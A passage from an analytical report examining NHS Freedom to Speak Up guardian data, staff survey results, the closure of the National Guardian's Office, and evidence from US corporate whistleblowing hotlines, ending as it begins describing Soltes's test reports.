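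The people harmed most by speaking up are among the least likely to appear in any of these numbers, because many will have left. Temporary staff can lose their work without being formally dismissed if the hospital stops offering them shifts. In a March 2026 review by the National Guardian's Office, temporary workers described fearing this, and 60.4% felt they had no voice in the NHS. The Office has also received reports of some guardians suffering detriment for speaking up in their roles.

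For these reasons the detriment rate is not the share of reporters who come to harm, though people easily mistake it for that. In its 2024/25 annual report, the office wrote that around 4% of *workers* believed they had experienced detriment because they had spoken up, when the figure was 4% of *cases*. The true share could be several times larger. If only one harmed reporter in four went back to a guardian, the 1,104 cases of 2025/26 would represent 4,416 people, equal to nearly 12% of that year's cases. Nobody knows the real fraction. The same report also records that 8% of the office's support calls in 2024/25 concerned detriment. This is no better as an estimate of harm, because people probably seek support when something has already gone wrong, but it shows how much the rate depends on which group is counted.

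### "Would you speak up again?"

Guardians ask reporters a standard question, "Given your experience, would you speak up again?", and record the reply as yes, no, maybe or I don't know. The National Guardian's Office's *Recruitment framework* tells guardians to always request feedback, but most cases end without any. The table shows how many replies guardians received and the breakdown by answer.

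| Year | Answers | Answers as share of cases | Yes | No | Maybe | I don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019/20 | 4,455 | 27.5% | 85.3% | 2.6% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| 2020/21 | 6,138 | 30.1% | 84.6% | 3.2% | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| 2021/22 | 5,939 | 29.2% | 85.3% | 2.9% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| 2022/23 | 7,204 | 28.6% | 83.2% | 3.4% | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| 2023/24 | 8,441 | 26.2% | 79.8% | 2.7% | 9.0% | 8.5% |
| 2024/25 | 9,435 | 24.7% | 79.6% | 3.1% | 8.0% | 9.3% |
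| 2025/26 | 10,387 | 27.5% | 75.9% | 2.8% | 7.0% | 14.3% |

Even in the best year, seven cases in ten produced no answer. In 2025/26 guardians logged 37,770 cases and received 10,387 answers, of which 7,880 were yes. If each answer belongs to a different case from that year, 27,383 cases have no answer. The true share of yes answers would be 21% (7,880 out of 37,770) if none of those reporters would have said yes, and 93% (35,263 out of 37,770) if all of them would have. The published 75.9% is therefore compatible with any true share from 21% to 93%.

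The assumption is not quite true, because the answer for a March case may arrive in May and count in the next year's figures, and a reporter who comes back to describe detriment has two cases but may answer only once. Neither should shift the range by much. Guardians also cannot reach some anonymous reporters to ask them. But even if none of the 4,665 anonymous reporters could have been asked, more than two-thirds of the other cases still have no answer.

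Neither extreme is likely, and it is hard to say which way the missing answers would lean. Guardians may hesitate to ask someone whose case ended badly, and that person may have left. A satisfied reporter may not bother to reply, while an angry one may write at length. Because the guardian who handled the case also asks the question, some reporters probably say yes out of politeness. The question also covers several experiences at once. A reporter might think the guardian was kind, the investigation useless and the months afterwards miserable, but has to answer in one word.

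Still, the fall from 85.3% to 75.9% deserves attention. If the people who answer are always ten points more positive than the rest, the level is wrong every year but the change is right. A change in who answers would spoil the comparison, but the share of cases with an answer was 27.5% at both ends of the series. For the true figure to have stayed level, the people who gave no answer would have had to become about 3.6 points more willing to speak up while those who answered became less willing. That shift is small enough to be possible, but there is no obvious reason why the two groups should have moved in opposite directions.

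It is less clear that reporters became disillusioned. The share answering "no" barely changed, and nearly all of the change since 2022/23 came from a large increase in "I don't know" answers. Among people who gave any other answer, the share saying "yes" fell modestly, from 92.2% in 2019/20 to 88.8% in 2022/23, and was still 88.5% in 2025/26.

Reporters may answer "I don't know" because they are still waiting to see what their employer does, or whether anyone will hold the report against them. Record-keeping may also explain why the answer became more common. Its share rose from 7.1% in October to December 2024 to 11.6% in the next quarter and 15.5% in the one after. The office launched its new records system in March 2025, so guardians may have used it to enter the January to March data. If some of them recorded people who never replied as "I don't know", the share would have risen without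 any change in opinion. By early 2026 it had fallen to 11.9%, and the share answering yes had recovered to 80.3%.

The share answering yes fell from 81.2% in the first half of 2024/25 to 74.1% in the first half of 2025/26. The office's final annual report, which had data for only those six months of the year, said the 74.1% figure showed "sustained confidence".

There may be no further national data to settle the matter, because the form NHS England now uses does not include this question. Employers can continue to ask it locally.

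### The figures as a warning system

Supporters of the data can accept most of this and still defend collecting it, because they want to know where to look. For that purpose, a figure can be too high or too low as long as it changes when something else does. According to the National Guardian's Office, NHS England combines the data with other indicators when deciding where to offer help, and puts them into the Model Health System, a service that guardians and leaders can use to examine their own organisation. At Lancashire and South Cumbria NHS Foundation Trust, the guardian, Ken Levins, runs a weekly dashboard for each locality. The trust also sends its services monthly heat maps of possible trouble spots, which the services compare with their own data.

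Data on anonymity and detriment are most useful close to the wards. If three people from one ward refuse to give their names in a month, where normally nobody does, a guardian has good reason to visit, whether the national anonymity rate is 9% or 12%. A single report of detriment calls for action whatever the average. In January 2025 the office issued guidance on responding to such reports, which recommends a risk assessment, and Protect gave guardians access to its own version.

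Percentages are less reliable warning signs because the numbers behind them are so small. A hospital trust with 150 cases a year and a 3% detriment rate would expect four or five detriment cases. If they occurred independently, chance alone would produce either fewer than two or more than seven in about one year out of seven. A board that saw the number fall from eight to one might therefore mistake chance for improvement.

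A ward with no detriment cases may treat its reporters well, or it may have frightened them into silence. A warning system based on these figures can therefore prompt an inquiry, but the absence of a warning does not show that an inquiry is unnecessary. Introducing the 2024/25 annual report to Parliament, the health minister Zubir Ahmed called it "particularly encouraging" that the detriment rate had remained low and stable while cases rose, and thought this suggested progress, but the same report included the office's warning that some detriment may go unreported.

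Outsiders will find the warnings harder to see from now on. For 2026/27, NHS England requires data only from trusts and integrated care boards (the regional bodies that plan local health services) and does not plan to publish the results centrally. Hospitals can still monitor their own wards, but researchers may no longer be able to compare hospitals.

### Asking reporters again months later

Contacting every reporter some months after their case closes, instead of waiting for the harmed ones to return, would provide much of the missing information. When a guardian refers a worker to another department, the office expects the guardian to keep the case open until the worker has heard the outcome. By then the manager usually knows about the concern, and the period when someone might retaliate may have only just begun.

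A guardian could call each person three and twelve months after they spoke up to ask whether the problem had gone, how managers and colleagues had behaved since, and whether they still had the same job. The calls would show when any harm happened, link it to the original report, and make it possible to calculate the rate of harm among everyone who spoke up in a given period.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital has 150 cases in a year, 18 of them from anonymous reporters whom the guardian cannot contact. Of the other 132 reporters, 106 answer and 16 describe detriment, which is 15% of those who answered. The rate among all 132 would be 12% if none of the 26 who did not reply had suffered detriment, and 32% if all of them had. That range is wide, but it excludes the 3% that the hospital would probably have published under the present system.

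Follow-up would take a guardian with 80 cases a year about 40 hours, or one working week, at two fifteen-minute calls per case. One guardian had already complained at the office's webinar that the role was becoming "very paperwork orientated". The calls also have to be discreet, since a message left on a ward telephone could expose the reporter. Some reporters would speak more freely to someone other than the guardian who had handled their case.

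People who have left would still be the hardest to reach. Guardians could ask reporters for a private telephone number or email address at the start. With reporters' consent, someone outside the hospital could also compare their rates of resignation, team changes and promotion with those of colleagues in similar jobs. The guardian should not give the personnel department a list of names to check, because that would tell the employer who had spoken up.

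A good estimate of harm alone would not show whether guardians protect people. Many people go to a guardian because they feel unheard elsewhere, and they may already be in conflict with their managers. They could suffer more harm than staff who take an ordinary problem to a friendly supervisor, even if the guardian does the job well. To tell whether guardians protect people, a hospital would have to ask the same questions of staff who spoke up by other routes, and compare people whose concerns were equally serious and whose managers were equally hostile at the start.

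## Staff surveys and field studies in the NHS

Guardians can question only the people who come to them. The NHS Staff Survey goes to every eligible employee of every English trust, so it also reaches people who told a manager instead, people who had nothing to report, and people who saw something wrong and kept quiet. The last group can be large. Many employees at Stafford Hospital knew about the problems there before its poor care and high death rates came to light in the late 2000s, according to *Openness in the NHS*, a study of staff and patient surveys.

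Sir Robert Francis led two inquiries into Stafford and then the 2015 review that recommended guardians. *Senior stakeholder views on policies to foster a culture of openness* recounts his finding that staff held back because they feared repercussions and because they thought speaking up was futile. The survey has questions on both.

### Four questions over five years

In two of the questions, staff say whether they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice and whether they are confident that their organisation would address them. The other two are equivalent questions about anything that concerns staff at work. The table shows the share who agreed or strongly agreed, from the NHS Staff Survey (2026), and guardians' case totals for the year beginning each April.

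| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure raising unsafe clinical practice | 75.17% | 72.07% | 71.47% | 71.56% | 71.10% |
| Confident the organisation would address it | 59.52% | 56.75% | 56.86% | 56.82% | 55.49% |
| Safe to speak up about anything | 62.08% | 61.54% | 62.35% | 61.83% | 60.29% |
| Confident the organisation would address it | 49.77% | 48.66% | 50.06% | 49.51% | 47.59% |
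| Guardian cases | 20,362 | 25,209 | 32,167 | 38,158 | 37,770 |

All four answers were at a five-year low in 2025. The figure for the third question was 60.3%. In its final annual report, the National Guardian's Office incorrectly gave 61.5%, which matches the 2022 result.

The 2025 survey ran from September to November. More than 1.5 million people received it and 766,285 replied, a response rate of 49%, down from 51% the year before. The national percentages use the 751,088 replies from the 206 trusts, weighted to adjust for differences in trusts' size and mix of occupations. With that many replies, chance would move a result by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

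Nonresponse is a bigger problem. In 2024, 51% of staff replied, and 61.83% of those felt safe to speak up about anything. If the response rate then fell to 49% only because people who felt safe stopped replying, the 2025 result would have been 60.27%, almost exactly the published figure. But if only four in five of those who stopped replying had felt safe, the result would have been 61.1%. That would explain only about half of the fall, so some of the decline is probably real.

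The survey also misses people who are especially vulnerable. Staff who work only temporary "bank" shifts and staff in general practice have separate surveys. Picker's *NHS staff report increasing pressure* adds that subcontractors' employees and people on long-term sick leave were not eligible. People who had left before September were also ineligible, so a nurse who resigned in July after her manager retaliated against her could not have taken part.

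The NHS Staff Survey's sub-score for raising concerns, on a scale from 0 to 10, fell from 6.45 to 6.37 in the 2025 results, and organisations disagreed about whether the fall was large enough to matter. The National Guardian's Office called it a concerning decline. NHS Employers' *NHS Staff Survey results 2025* (2026) counted only two of the survey's 21 sub-scores as having worsened, and this was not one of them. Patient Safety Learning, a charity that campaigns on patient safety, saw no significant change and regarded the lack of improvement as the scandal. A year earlier, the National Guardian's Office's *Speaking up in healthcare* (2025) had described the culture as "stagnant".

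### Setting the survey beside the cases

Between 2021/22 and 2025/26 the number of guardian cases rose by 85%, while staff became less confident on all four survey questions. Growing trust across the workforce therefore does not explain the extra cases. The people who used guardians may have trusted them more, but the survey has no question about guardians.

HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, reported that the share of staff who felt secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice was nearly five points higher in 2021 than in 2017. Cases nearly tripled over about the same period. Neither this rise in confidence nor the decline since shows whether guardians affected it, because the pandemic, staff shortages and pay disputes all fell within these years, and any of them could have changed how staff felt about their employers.

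The share of NHS staff confident that their organisation would act on a concern was 56% in 2015, the year before the National Guardian's Office opened, and 55.5% in 2025. This is disappointing for anyone who hoped guardians would persuade staff that speaking up works, but guardians may still have helped, because confidence might have fallen without them.

Guardians could have only a small direct effect on the survey result. Trust guardians recorded 33,609 cases in 2025/26, about one for every 45 people invited to take part in the survey. If each case came from a different person who would have felt unsafe without the guardian's help and now felt safe, the national result would rise by about two percentage points, or less if some of them had already felt safe. A larger effect would have to come through colleagues who heard that somebody had spoken up and come to no harm.

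The survey gives some evidence against one explanation for the rise in cases, that staff turned to guardians because their managers had stopped listening. The share of staff who said their immediate manager took effective action to help with problems rose from 64.7% in 2021 to 68.1% in 2025. The shares who thought their manager was interested in listening and cared about their concerns also rose. Staff seem to have grown happier with their immediate managers and less happy with the wider organisation. But guardians deal with a small minority of staff, and the worst managers may have got worse even as the average improved.

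Ambulance trusts went against the national trend, with the share of staff who felt safe to speak up about anything rising from 51.4% in 2021 to 54.5% in 2025, although it remained the lowest of any type of trust. The National Guardian's Office, which had reviewed the sector, credited its improvement work. But the share of ambulance staff who said their manager worked with them to understand problems rose much more, from 55.5% to 64.6%. Better managers could explain why more staff felt safe to speak up, without any help from guardians.

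### Harassment, where the survey counts silence

None of the four questions shows whether a person had a concern and kept it to themselves. The survey comes close for harassment and violence, because staff who say they experienced either in the past year are also asked whether they or a colleague reported it. The number of reports can therefore be divided by the number of people affected. Guardians' returns don't allow this because they lack the second number.

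| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced harassment, bullying or abuse from managers | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Experienced it from other colleagues | 18.7% | 17.0% |
| Experienced it from patients or the public | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Of those affected, they or a colleague reported it | 48.9% | 54.9% |
| Of those who experienced violence, they or a colleague reported it | 71.5% | 75.4% |

These answers suggest a healthier workplace. Fewer people experienced abuse, and a larger share of those who did said they or a colleague had reported it. Staff became more willing to report abuse even as they lost confidence that their employer would address concerns in general.

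The share of harassment that somebody reported grew by a factor of 1.12, while guardian cases grew by a factor of 1.85. If staff became more willing to raise other concerns to the same degree, most of the growth in cases must have had causes other than greater willingness to report.

That "if" is a large assumption, because much of the harassment came from patients and their relatives, and reporting a drunk patient takes less courage than reporting a consultant. The survey also does not show who received the reports or whether they led to anything. On errors and near misses, which were covered by separate questions, 67.3% of staff said their organisation takes action to prevent a repeat, but 39.0% did not agree that they hear about changes made as a result.

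Adding the same two questions about safety concerns to the existing questionnaire would give a yearly estimate of unheard concerns for every trust in England.

### Field studies of guardians

Staff surveys cannot show what guardians do day to day. The main independent study of this question is *Implementation of 'Freedom to Speak Up Guardians'* (2022), by Aled Jones and colleagues, which looked at acute and mental health trusts. The National Institute for Health and Care Research funded it. The team reviewed the international literature on getting health workers to speak up, interviewed 87 guardians by telephone, and then carried out case studies in six trusts, where they observed the guardians' work and interviewed others involved in it, including staff who had spoken up.

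The researchers found that trusts had implemented the role very differently, with different amounts of protected time, money and support. Many guardians said they were short of time, which limited how well they could respond to concerns and learn from their own data. The researchers therefore thought that comparing guardians' effectiveness would mean little without allowing for these differences. National case figures do not allow for them because they do not include guardians' hours.

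Interviews can show how guardians do their job, but they are weak evidence of whether guardians make patients safer. Guardians have reasons to describe their role as valuable, and staff who agree to be interviewed may view the scheme more favourably than those who refuse.

Later evidence suggests that the unevenness persisted. James and West's *Future of F2SU* describes master's degree research, carried out almost nine years after the role began, that echoed the earlier findings. It also notes wide differences in guardians' pay, seniority and professional background. The National Guardian's Office's *Nine out of ten guardians would recommend role to others* (2025) reports a survey from May and June 2025 in which guardians wanted better support, though most were positive about the job. Of the 184 support calls the office took in 2025/26, 37.2% came from guardians who needed help with the role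 itself, often because leaders gave them little backing or too little protected time.

None of this research isolates the effect of guardians on safety, including the comparisons that come closest to measuring outcomes. Howell and colleagues' data on incident reports and deaths stop in 2013, before guardians existed, and GSL compared case counts with inspection ratings without adjusting for organisation size.

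The effect of guardians is hard to test properly because the NHS Standard Contract requires every provider to have one, so there are no trusts without one to compare against. Social care might provide a comparison. The government cancelled a 2021 plan to introduce guardians there, but some local authorities, such as Leeds, adopted the model anyway. Researchers could compare them with similar authorities that did not.

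Researchers could study the effect of guardians' hours by comparing NHS trusts that doubled them with trusts that left them unchanged, following both groups' survey scores for several years. They would need many trusts, because small changes at a single trust are hard to distinguish from chance. A trust with 5,000 staff and a 49% response rate gets about 2,450 replies. Even if those behave like a random sample, a change of less than about 2.8 points from one year to the next could easily be chance. None of the four national results in the 2025 survey fell by that much in a year.

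They would also have to account for how the trusts were chosen. The National Guardian's Office ran five board training sessions in 2025/26, mainly for organisations that had low survey scores or had asked for help. An unusually low score tends to be followed by a higher one even without intervention, because it was partly due to chance. If these organisations' scores rise, the training will look effective even if it did nothing.

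### The decision to close the National Guardian's Office

The office closed before anyone had run such a test. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (July 2025) recommended moving the office's work elsewhere. The health secretary had asked Dr Penny Dash to examine six patient-safety organisations for the review.

Dash's argument was mostly about structure. Around 40 organisations had a formal role in the quality of care, not counting the main regulator, the Care Quality Commission, or the bodies that buy and provide care. She thought too many functions sat outside the hospitals and other employers who could improve care. Guardians now worked inside those employers and also had support from NHS England, so she judged that the National Guardian's Office duplicated others' work. The office also sat within the Commission, which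 she thought left it distant from the people it needed to support and influence. She expected that making employers responsible would raise the profile of staff concerns and "allow a more rapid response". The Commission would check that employers did the job.

In her description of the office, Dash cited the growth in cases and the share of staff who felt secure raising clinical concerns, which rose from 68% in 2015 to 75% in 2021 and fell to 71.5% in 2023. But in the summary of her findings, she did not use these figures to argue that the office had succeeded or failed. She also did not estimate there how closing it would affect people who speak up, although she criticised other bodies for making recommendations without data on their expected impact. The saving was modest, since the office had the equivalent of 16 full-time staff and £1.5 million a year, while Dash put the cost of the various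 new safety bodies at £60 million a year or more.

Her only testable prediction is that responses will become faster. The national return does not record how long employers take to respond, so nobody can use it to check this.

The health secretary, Wes Streeting, accepted all nine of Dash's recommendations on the day the review came out. Streeting (2025) told Parliament that patient and staff voice "should not be kept at arm's length". The main question for both critics and supporters of the office was whether being at arm's length had been a weakness or the source of its value.

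Protect supported reform. It had told a public inquiry in December 2024 that some callers to its advice line found guardians very helpful, but that many said their guardian had given them no meaningful support. People who call a whistleblowing advice line are more likely than most to have had a bad experience, so this is weak evidence of how common such failures are. Protect blamed a confused role, which left guardians unsure whether to support the whistleblower, escalate the concern or hold the trust to account, and caseloads that mixed personal grievances with serious warnings. It wanted guardians to concentrate on supporting individuals and leave culture to boards. It also wanted the Commission to enforce legal standards for handling concerns, as a national whistleblowing officer does in Scotland.

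Patient Safety Learning (2026) objected more directly, arguing that employers committed to speaking up would manage well under the new system, but those that most needed watching would gain more control over their own arrangements, with only infrequent inspections to expose them. It cited the Jones study's evidence that the role already varied widely between trusts and expected the differences to grow. It also doubted that NHS England could credibly analyse staff survey results about the service it runs, since it would appear to be judging its own performance.

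NHS England's consultation in early 2026 found support for change. Many of those consulted felt that the office's reviews of particular groups and organisations had not had the intended impact. Some guardians and others worried about moving confidential advice into NHS England, which acts as a regulator. NHS England promised to keep that advice suitably separate from its work on whistleblowing cases.

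### What data remain

The office closed on 30 June 2026, three months later than first planned. The closure changed what outsiders can find out.

| Information | Before the closure | Since 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in trusts and integrated care boards | Quarterly, public | Quarterly, through the Model Health System; no central publication planned |
| Cases in general practice, hospices and private providers | Quarterly, public | National collection paused for 2026/27; employers should keep their own figures |
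| "Would you speak up again?" | Quarterly, public | Not on the national form |
| Reviews of particular groups or organisations | About one a year, public | Stopped; NHS England will share themes from other sources |
| Register of guardians | Public | Closed; employers list guardians on their own websites |
| NHS Staff Survey | Annual, public | Outside the transfer |

In January, NHS England's *Future of Freedom to Speak Up* proposed annual reporting and "published insights". By April the plan was to share insight routinely with guardian networks and give wider access to the figures through the Model Health System. The survey therefore becomes the main national source on speaking up that anyone can read. The Care Quality Commission also uses it to help decide whom to inspect, according to NHS England's *NHS Staff Survey in England*.

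Researchers can still match the old case data with survey results for individual trusts up to 2025/26. For later years they will depend on employers for case data. NHS England's *Freedom to Speak Up development and support* tells every organisation to review its own data at board level, and some trusts, such as University Hospitals Sussex, publish the reports their boards receive.

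## Company hotlines: report volume, lawsuits and test reports

In the United States, researchers can compare how much people use hotlines at hundreds of companies with the lawsuits and fines those companies later face. These outcome data are better than those available for guardians or ombuds offices. But unlike a guardian, the person who takes down a hotline report does not stay with the reporter through what follows, so hotline data are little help in judging how well an intermediary supports people.

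American companies have strong legal reasons to have a hotline. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to let employees submit concerns about accounting confidentially and anonymously. Under federal sentencing guidelines, a convicted company's fine can be up to 95% lower if it already had an effective compliance programme, according to Soltes's *The Difficulty of Being Good* (2018). In 1994, only 51% of the thousand largest American companies had a hotline. Practically all listed companies now say they have one, although a company can formally meet the requirement with a hotline that nobody uses. Since 2008, 244 companies have admitted that their whistleblower policy or hotline was missing or inadequate, according to Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk*.

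### Report volume and later lawsuits

The main study of outcomes is Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), which analysed nearly two million reports made to more than 1,000 listed US companies. The data came from NAVEX Global, the largest provider of hotline systems, which withheld names and everything reporters had written in their own words. The data cover 2004 to 2017, according to Welch's article in Security Magazine.

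Only 8.1% of the reports were about workplace safety. Personnel matters such as discrimination and harassment made up 54.9%, business integrity 15.7% and misuse of company assets 11.8%. Accounting, the subject for which Congress had required the hotlines, made up 0.7%.

The professors judged how actively a company used its system by how many reports it received, how much information the reports contained, and how often managers looked at them. They then tested whether report volume predicted later government fines and lawsuits. Their regressions controlled for related characteristics of the companies, in effect comparing companies that were alike in those respects but received different numbers of reports. Fines and lawsuits should have risen with report volume if a high volume mainly meant that a company had more problems, and fallen if reports let managers fix problems early.

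Stubben and Welch found that companies with more internal reports had fewer fines and fewer material lawsuits, and that the amounts involved were lower. The percentages often quoted with this finding come from a 2018 draft, which Stubben and Welch summarised in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

| | 2018 draft | 2020 article |
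|---|---|---|
| Companies | Over 900 | Over 1,000 |
| Measure of use | Activity, gauged in three ways | Report volume |
| Lawsuits in the next year | 3.9% fewer pending; settlements 8.9% lower | Fewer and smaller |
| Lawsuits in the next three years | 6.9% fewer pending; settlements 20.4% lower | |
| Government fines | | Fewer and smaller |

The draft's percentages are for a rise of one standard deviation in hotline use, which is a large difference between companies. If use followed a bell curve, a company one standard deviation above the average would use its hotline more than about 84% of the others. With that rise, a company that would otherwise have had ten lawsuits pending over the three years would have about nine, and $10 million in settlements would become about $8 million. The 20.4% settlement figure is less certain than the other three-year figure, because a few very large settlements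 can make up most of a total.

Every company in the data already had a NAVEX system, so the study compares hotlines that receive more reports with those that receive fewer. It cannot show what a company gains by installing a hotline. Studies of guardians in England have the same limit, because every NHS trust must have one.

### Do the reports prevent the lawsuits?

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more hotline reports had fewer lawsuits. Hidden differences in how much goes wrong at each company cannot easily explain this, because companies with worse problems should have more of both. They also found no sign that active hotlines were associated with more reports to regulators, as might have happened if hotlines encouraged people to take complaints outside.

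A different hidden factor, good management, would also produce what they found. Good managers may encourage staff to report and, separately, avoid doing things that get a company sued. For example, even if hotline reports had no effect, well-run companies might advertise their hotlines, receive two reports per 100 employees and face eight lawsuits each, while badly run companies received one report per 100 employees and faced ten lawsuits each. A researcher who could not see which companies were well run would find that twice as many reports went with 20% fewer lawsuits.

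The draft contains evidence for this explanation. Companies were less likely to use their hotlines actively if they had weaker corporate governance or if their accounts showed more signs of managers adjusting earnings, although the authors pointed out that an active hotline might also prevent such adjustments. More active companies were older and more profitable.

Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos (2019), in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, studied lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue over fraud against the government. Whistleblowers had reported internally first in only half the cases, and were less likely to do so at companies with weaker governance. Those companies were also less likely to investigate and more likely to retaliate. Weak governance thus seems to both reduce internal reports and increase the risk of a lawsuit.

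Controlling for governance and profitability removes some of this problem, but no database records whether a chief executive wants to hear bad news. The lawsuits came after the reports, but that doesn't help much because a company's management usually changes little from one year to the next. Causation might also run backwards, because managers who expect to be sued may be slow to publicise a hotline. Stubben and Welch note that managers may see one as a "digital paper trail" that opponents could demand in court.

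The authors wrote in the blog post that a larger number of reports indicates an effort by management to get ahead of problems. If so, that effort may be preventing the lawsuits, and the reports may be a by-product. In that case, a board that ordered managers to double the number of reports would get more reports but not fewer lawsuits.

An experiment could separate the effect of a hotline from the effect of good management. A large company could pick half of its sites at random, promote the hotline heavily there for three years, and change nothing at the other sites. Report volume would then differ between the groups for a reason unrelated to how well managers ran each site. If the promoted sites had fewer injuries and complaints to regulators, the difference could be attributed to the hotline.

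An independent test of Stubben and Welch's original result would need data from a source other than NAVEX, which supplied theirs. NAVEX sells hotlines, so it has an obvious interest in the conclusion that busy hotlines are healthy, and it promoted the findings on its website under the title *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*. There is no sign that the company influenced the analysis, and the article went through peer review at a leading accounting journal, but researchers who want to check it need NAVEX's permission. Further work by the same pair, described in Corporate Board Member's *When Lack Of A Red Flag Is A Red Flag*, extended the finding to second-hand reports, which come from people who had not seen the events themselves. It found fewer lawsuits and fines where there were more of these reports. This work also used NAVEX data, so it is not an independent replication.

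### Lawsuits as a measure of safety

Even if hotlines prevent lawsuits, they may not make workers safer. A loose guardrail that has not yet injured anyone does not lead to a lawsuit, and an injured worker may never sue. Only about one report in twelve concerned workplace safety.

Hotlines can also reduce what a company pays without reducing the harm. In some American harassment cases, an employer can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedures. Soltes describes how a well-advertised hotline helps an employer show both. The same harassment could therefore lead to a smaller settlement, or none, at a company with a busy hotline. Prosecutors and judges may also treat a company more leniently if its compliance programme looks effective, so some of the reduction in fines could be due to that leniency.

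The study still gives boards a reason not to treat few reports as a good sign, which is a common mistake. Across more than 1,000 companies, those with fewer reports did not have fewer legal problems. According to NAVEX, Stubben and Welch spoke to compliance officers at companies whose executives had set a goal of zero reports, which a company can easily reach by not telling anyone that the hotline exists.

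That is weaker than the claim that more reports mean a healthier company. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* credited the study with clearing up some of the uncertainty about whether heavy use reflects a healthy culture or a toxic one. But the study's finding is about the average company, and a sudden rise in reports at any one company may still mean that a new plant manager is cutting corners. Evidence from English health care is also less encouraging, since Howell and colleagues found no significant link between hospitals' incident reporting and deaths.

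### What the benchmarks count

Companies that want to know whether their report volume is high or low usually turn to NAVEX. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports received in 2025 by 4,052 organisations with about 77 million employees. Most of its figures are medians, which means NAVEX calculates the number for each organisation and reports the middle one.

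| Measure | 2025 | How NAVEX calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports per 100 employees | 1.65 | All reports divided by employees, times 100 |
| Anonymous share | 55% | Anonymous reports divided by all reports |
| Anonymous reporters who returned | 31% | Anonymous reports whose reporter came back at least once, divided by all anonymous reports |
| Substantiated, all allegations | 44% | Wholly or partly correct, divided by all that investigators decided either way |
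| Substantiated, named reporters | 50% | As above |
| Substantiated, anonymous reporters | 34% | As above |
| Substantiated, retaliation claims | 16% | As above, but pooled across all organisations |

The first figure is a record, up from 1.57 in each of the two previous years and from a low of 1.26 in 2021. The middle 80% of organisations range from 0.3 to 13.6, so a company can be far from the median without being unusual.

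Part of that variation comes from counting rules. Organisations that log concerns from every source, including conversations with managers and emails, had a median of 2.36 reports per 100 employees, compared with 1.06 for those that log only web forms and phone calls. A company could more than double its reporting rate simply by logging concerns raised with managers. A guardian's total similarly depends on which conversations are recorded as cases.

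NAVEX also excludes organisations with fewer than ten reports in the year. This makes the medians more stable, but it removes the hotlines with few reports, which a safety regulator would most want to examine. It also inflates the figures for small employers. A company with 500 staff is included only if it receives at least two reports per 100 employees, which is already above the overall median. Organisations with fewer than 2,500 employees have the highest median of any size group, 3.27, and this rule must account for some of it.

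The anonymous share depends just as heavily on how it is calculated. In the NAVEX data, 55% of reports at the median organisation are anonymous, and Safecall (2026), another hotline company, gives a figure of 56% for all its cases. But weighting each type of report in the NAVEX data by its volume gives only about 28%. Large employers probably explain most of the gap, because they log many concerns raised in person. At the median organisation, only 3% of reports from such channels are anonymous, compared with 50% by phone and 71% through the web.

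Only 12.4% of cases brought to English guardians were anonymous, a much smaller share than on company hotlines. People may be more willing to give their name to a colleague who can explain what will happen than to a contractor's web form. But people also bring different problems to guardians than to hotlines, so the comparison does not show that guardians inspire more trust.

Investigators substantiate a third of the anonymous allegations on which they reach a verdict, and half of the named ones. Anonymous reporters are not necessarily less truthful. Only 31% of them returned to the system after reporting, so investigators usually could not ask them follow-up questions. The subject of the report also matters. Investigators substantiated 74% of data privacy reports, of which 8% were anonymous, and 32% of discrimination reports, of which 40% were anonymous. A computer log can prove that someone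 sent a file to the wrong person, but it can seldom prove why a manager passed somebody over for promotion.

NAVEX's substantiation rate excludes reports that contained too little information to decide, and there could be many of them. If a company received 100 anonymous reports, confirmed 17, rejected 33 and could not decide on the other 50, its published rate would be 34%, although it had confirmed only 17% of the reports. Boards that use substantiation rates also need to see the number of undecided cases.

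#### Retaliation claims

The 16% rate for retaliation is the lowest of the 24 types of report that NAVEX tracks, and it fell from 18% in 2024. Retaliation claims made up 1.2% of all reports, or roughly 28,000. Some of those claims will be mistaken, and others will be true but impossible to prove, because a manager can nearly always find another reason for a bad appraisal. The employer is also judging its own managers, and a finding of retaliation could be used against it in court. The rate cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

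English guardians, by contrast, record detriment whenever the reporter says it happened. They recorded 1,104 cases in 2025/26. If investigators had upheld those cases at the American rate, the official total would have been about 180. The English count includes some mistaken claims, and the American one leaves out many people whom a manager did punish. Anyone comparing retaliation across countries or companies needs to know how each one counted cases.

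#### What happens after a report

The median time to close a case rose from 21 to 28 days in 2025. NAVEX suggests several possible causes, including staff cuts and more complicated cases, but says it cannot tell from its data which are responsible. It also warns that a case closed on the day it arrived has often been passed to another department, where the investigation continues but is not visible in NAVEX's data.

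Organisations took no action on 22.4% of substantiated reports about the environment, health or safety, which is the most useful figure for safety but gets less attention. In 20.0% of cases the organisation disciplined someone, in 13.5% somebody left the company, and in 12.1% the organisation changed or reviewed a policy. None of NAVEX's seven outcome categories records whether the hazard is gone. A repaired guardrail, for example, would presumably be counted under "Other", if at all.

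NAVEX, which sells hotline software and tailored versions of these benchmarks, presents record report volumes as evidence that reporting systems "remain strong and widely used". The arithmetic may be sound, but this interpretation serves its business, and volumes could also have risen because more went wrong at work.

### Four invented inquiries

All these figures come from reports that reached the company, so they cannot distinguish a hotline whose phone line is dead from one at a company where nobody has a concern. In *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School addressed this problem by sending test reports to nearly 250 companies. A test report is an invented or staged inquiry that someone sends to a channel to see how it responds.

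He drew a random sample of 250 from 685 large and medium-sized listed American companies. He then looked for each company's hotline where an employee might look, usually in the code of conduct, and tried the phone numbers and web addresses. After that he sent up to four anonymous inquiries to companies with a working web form or email address:

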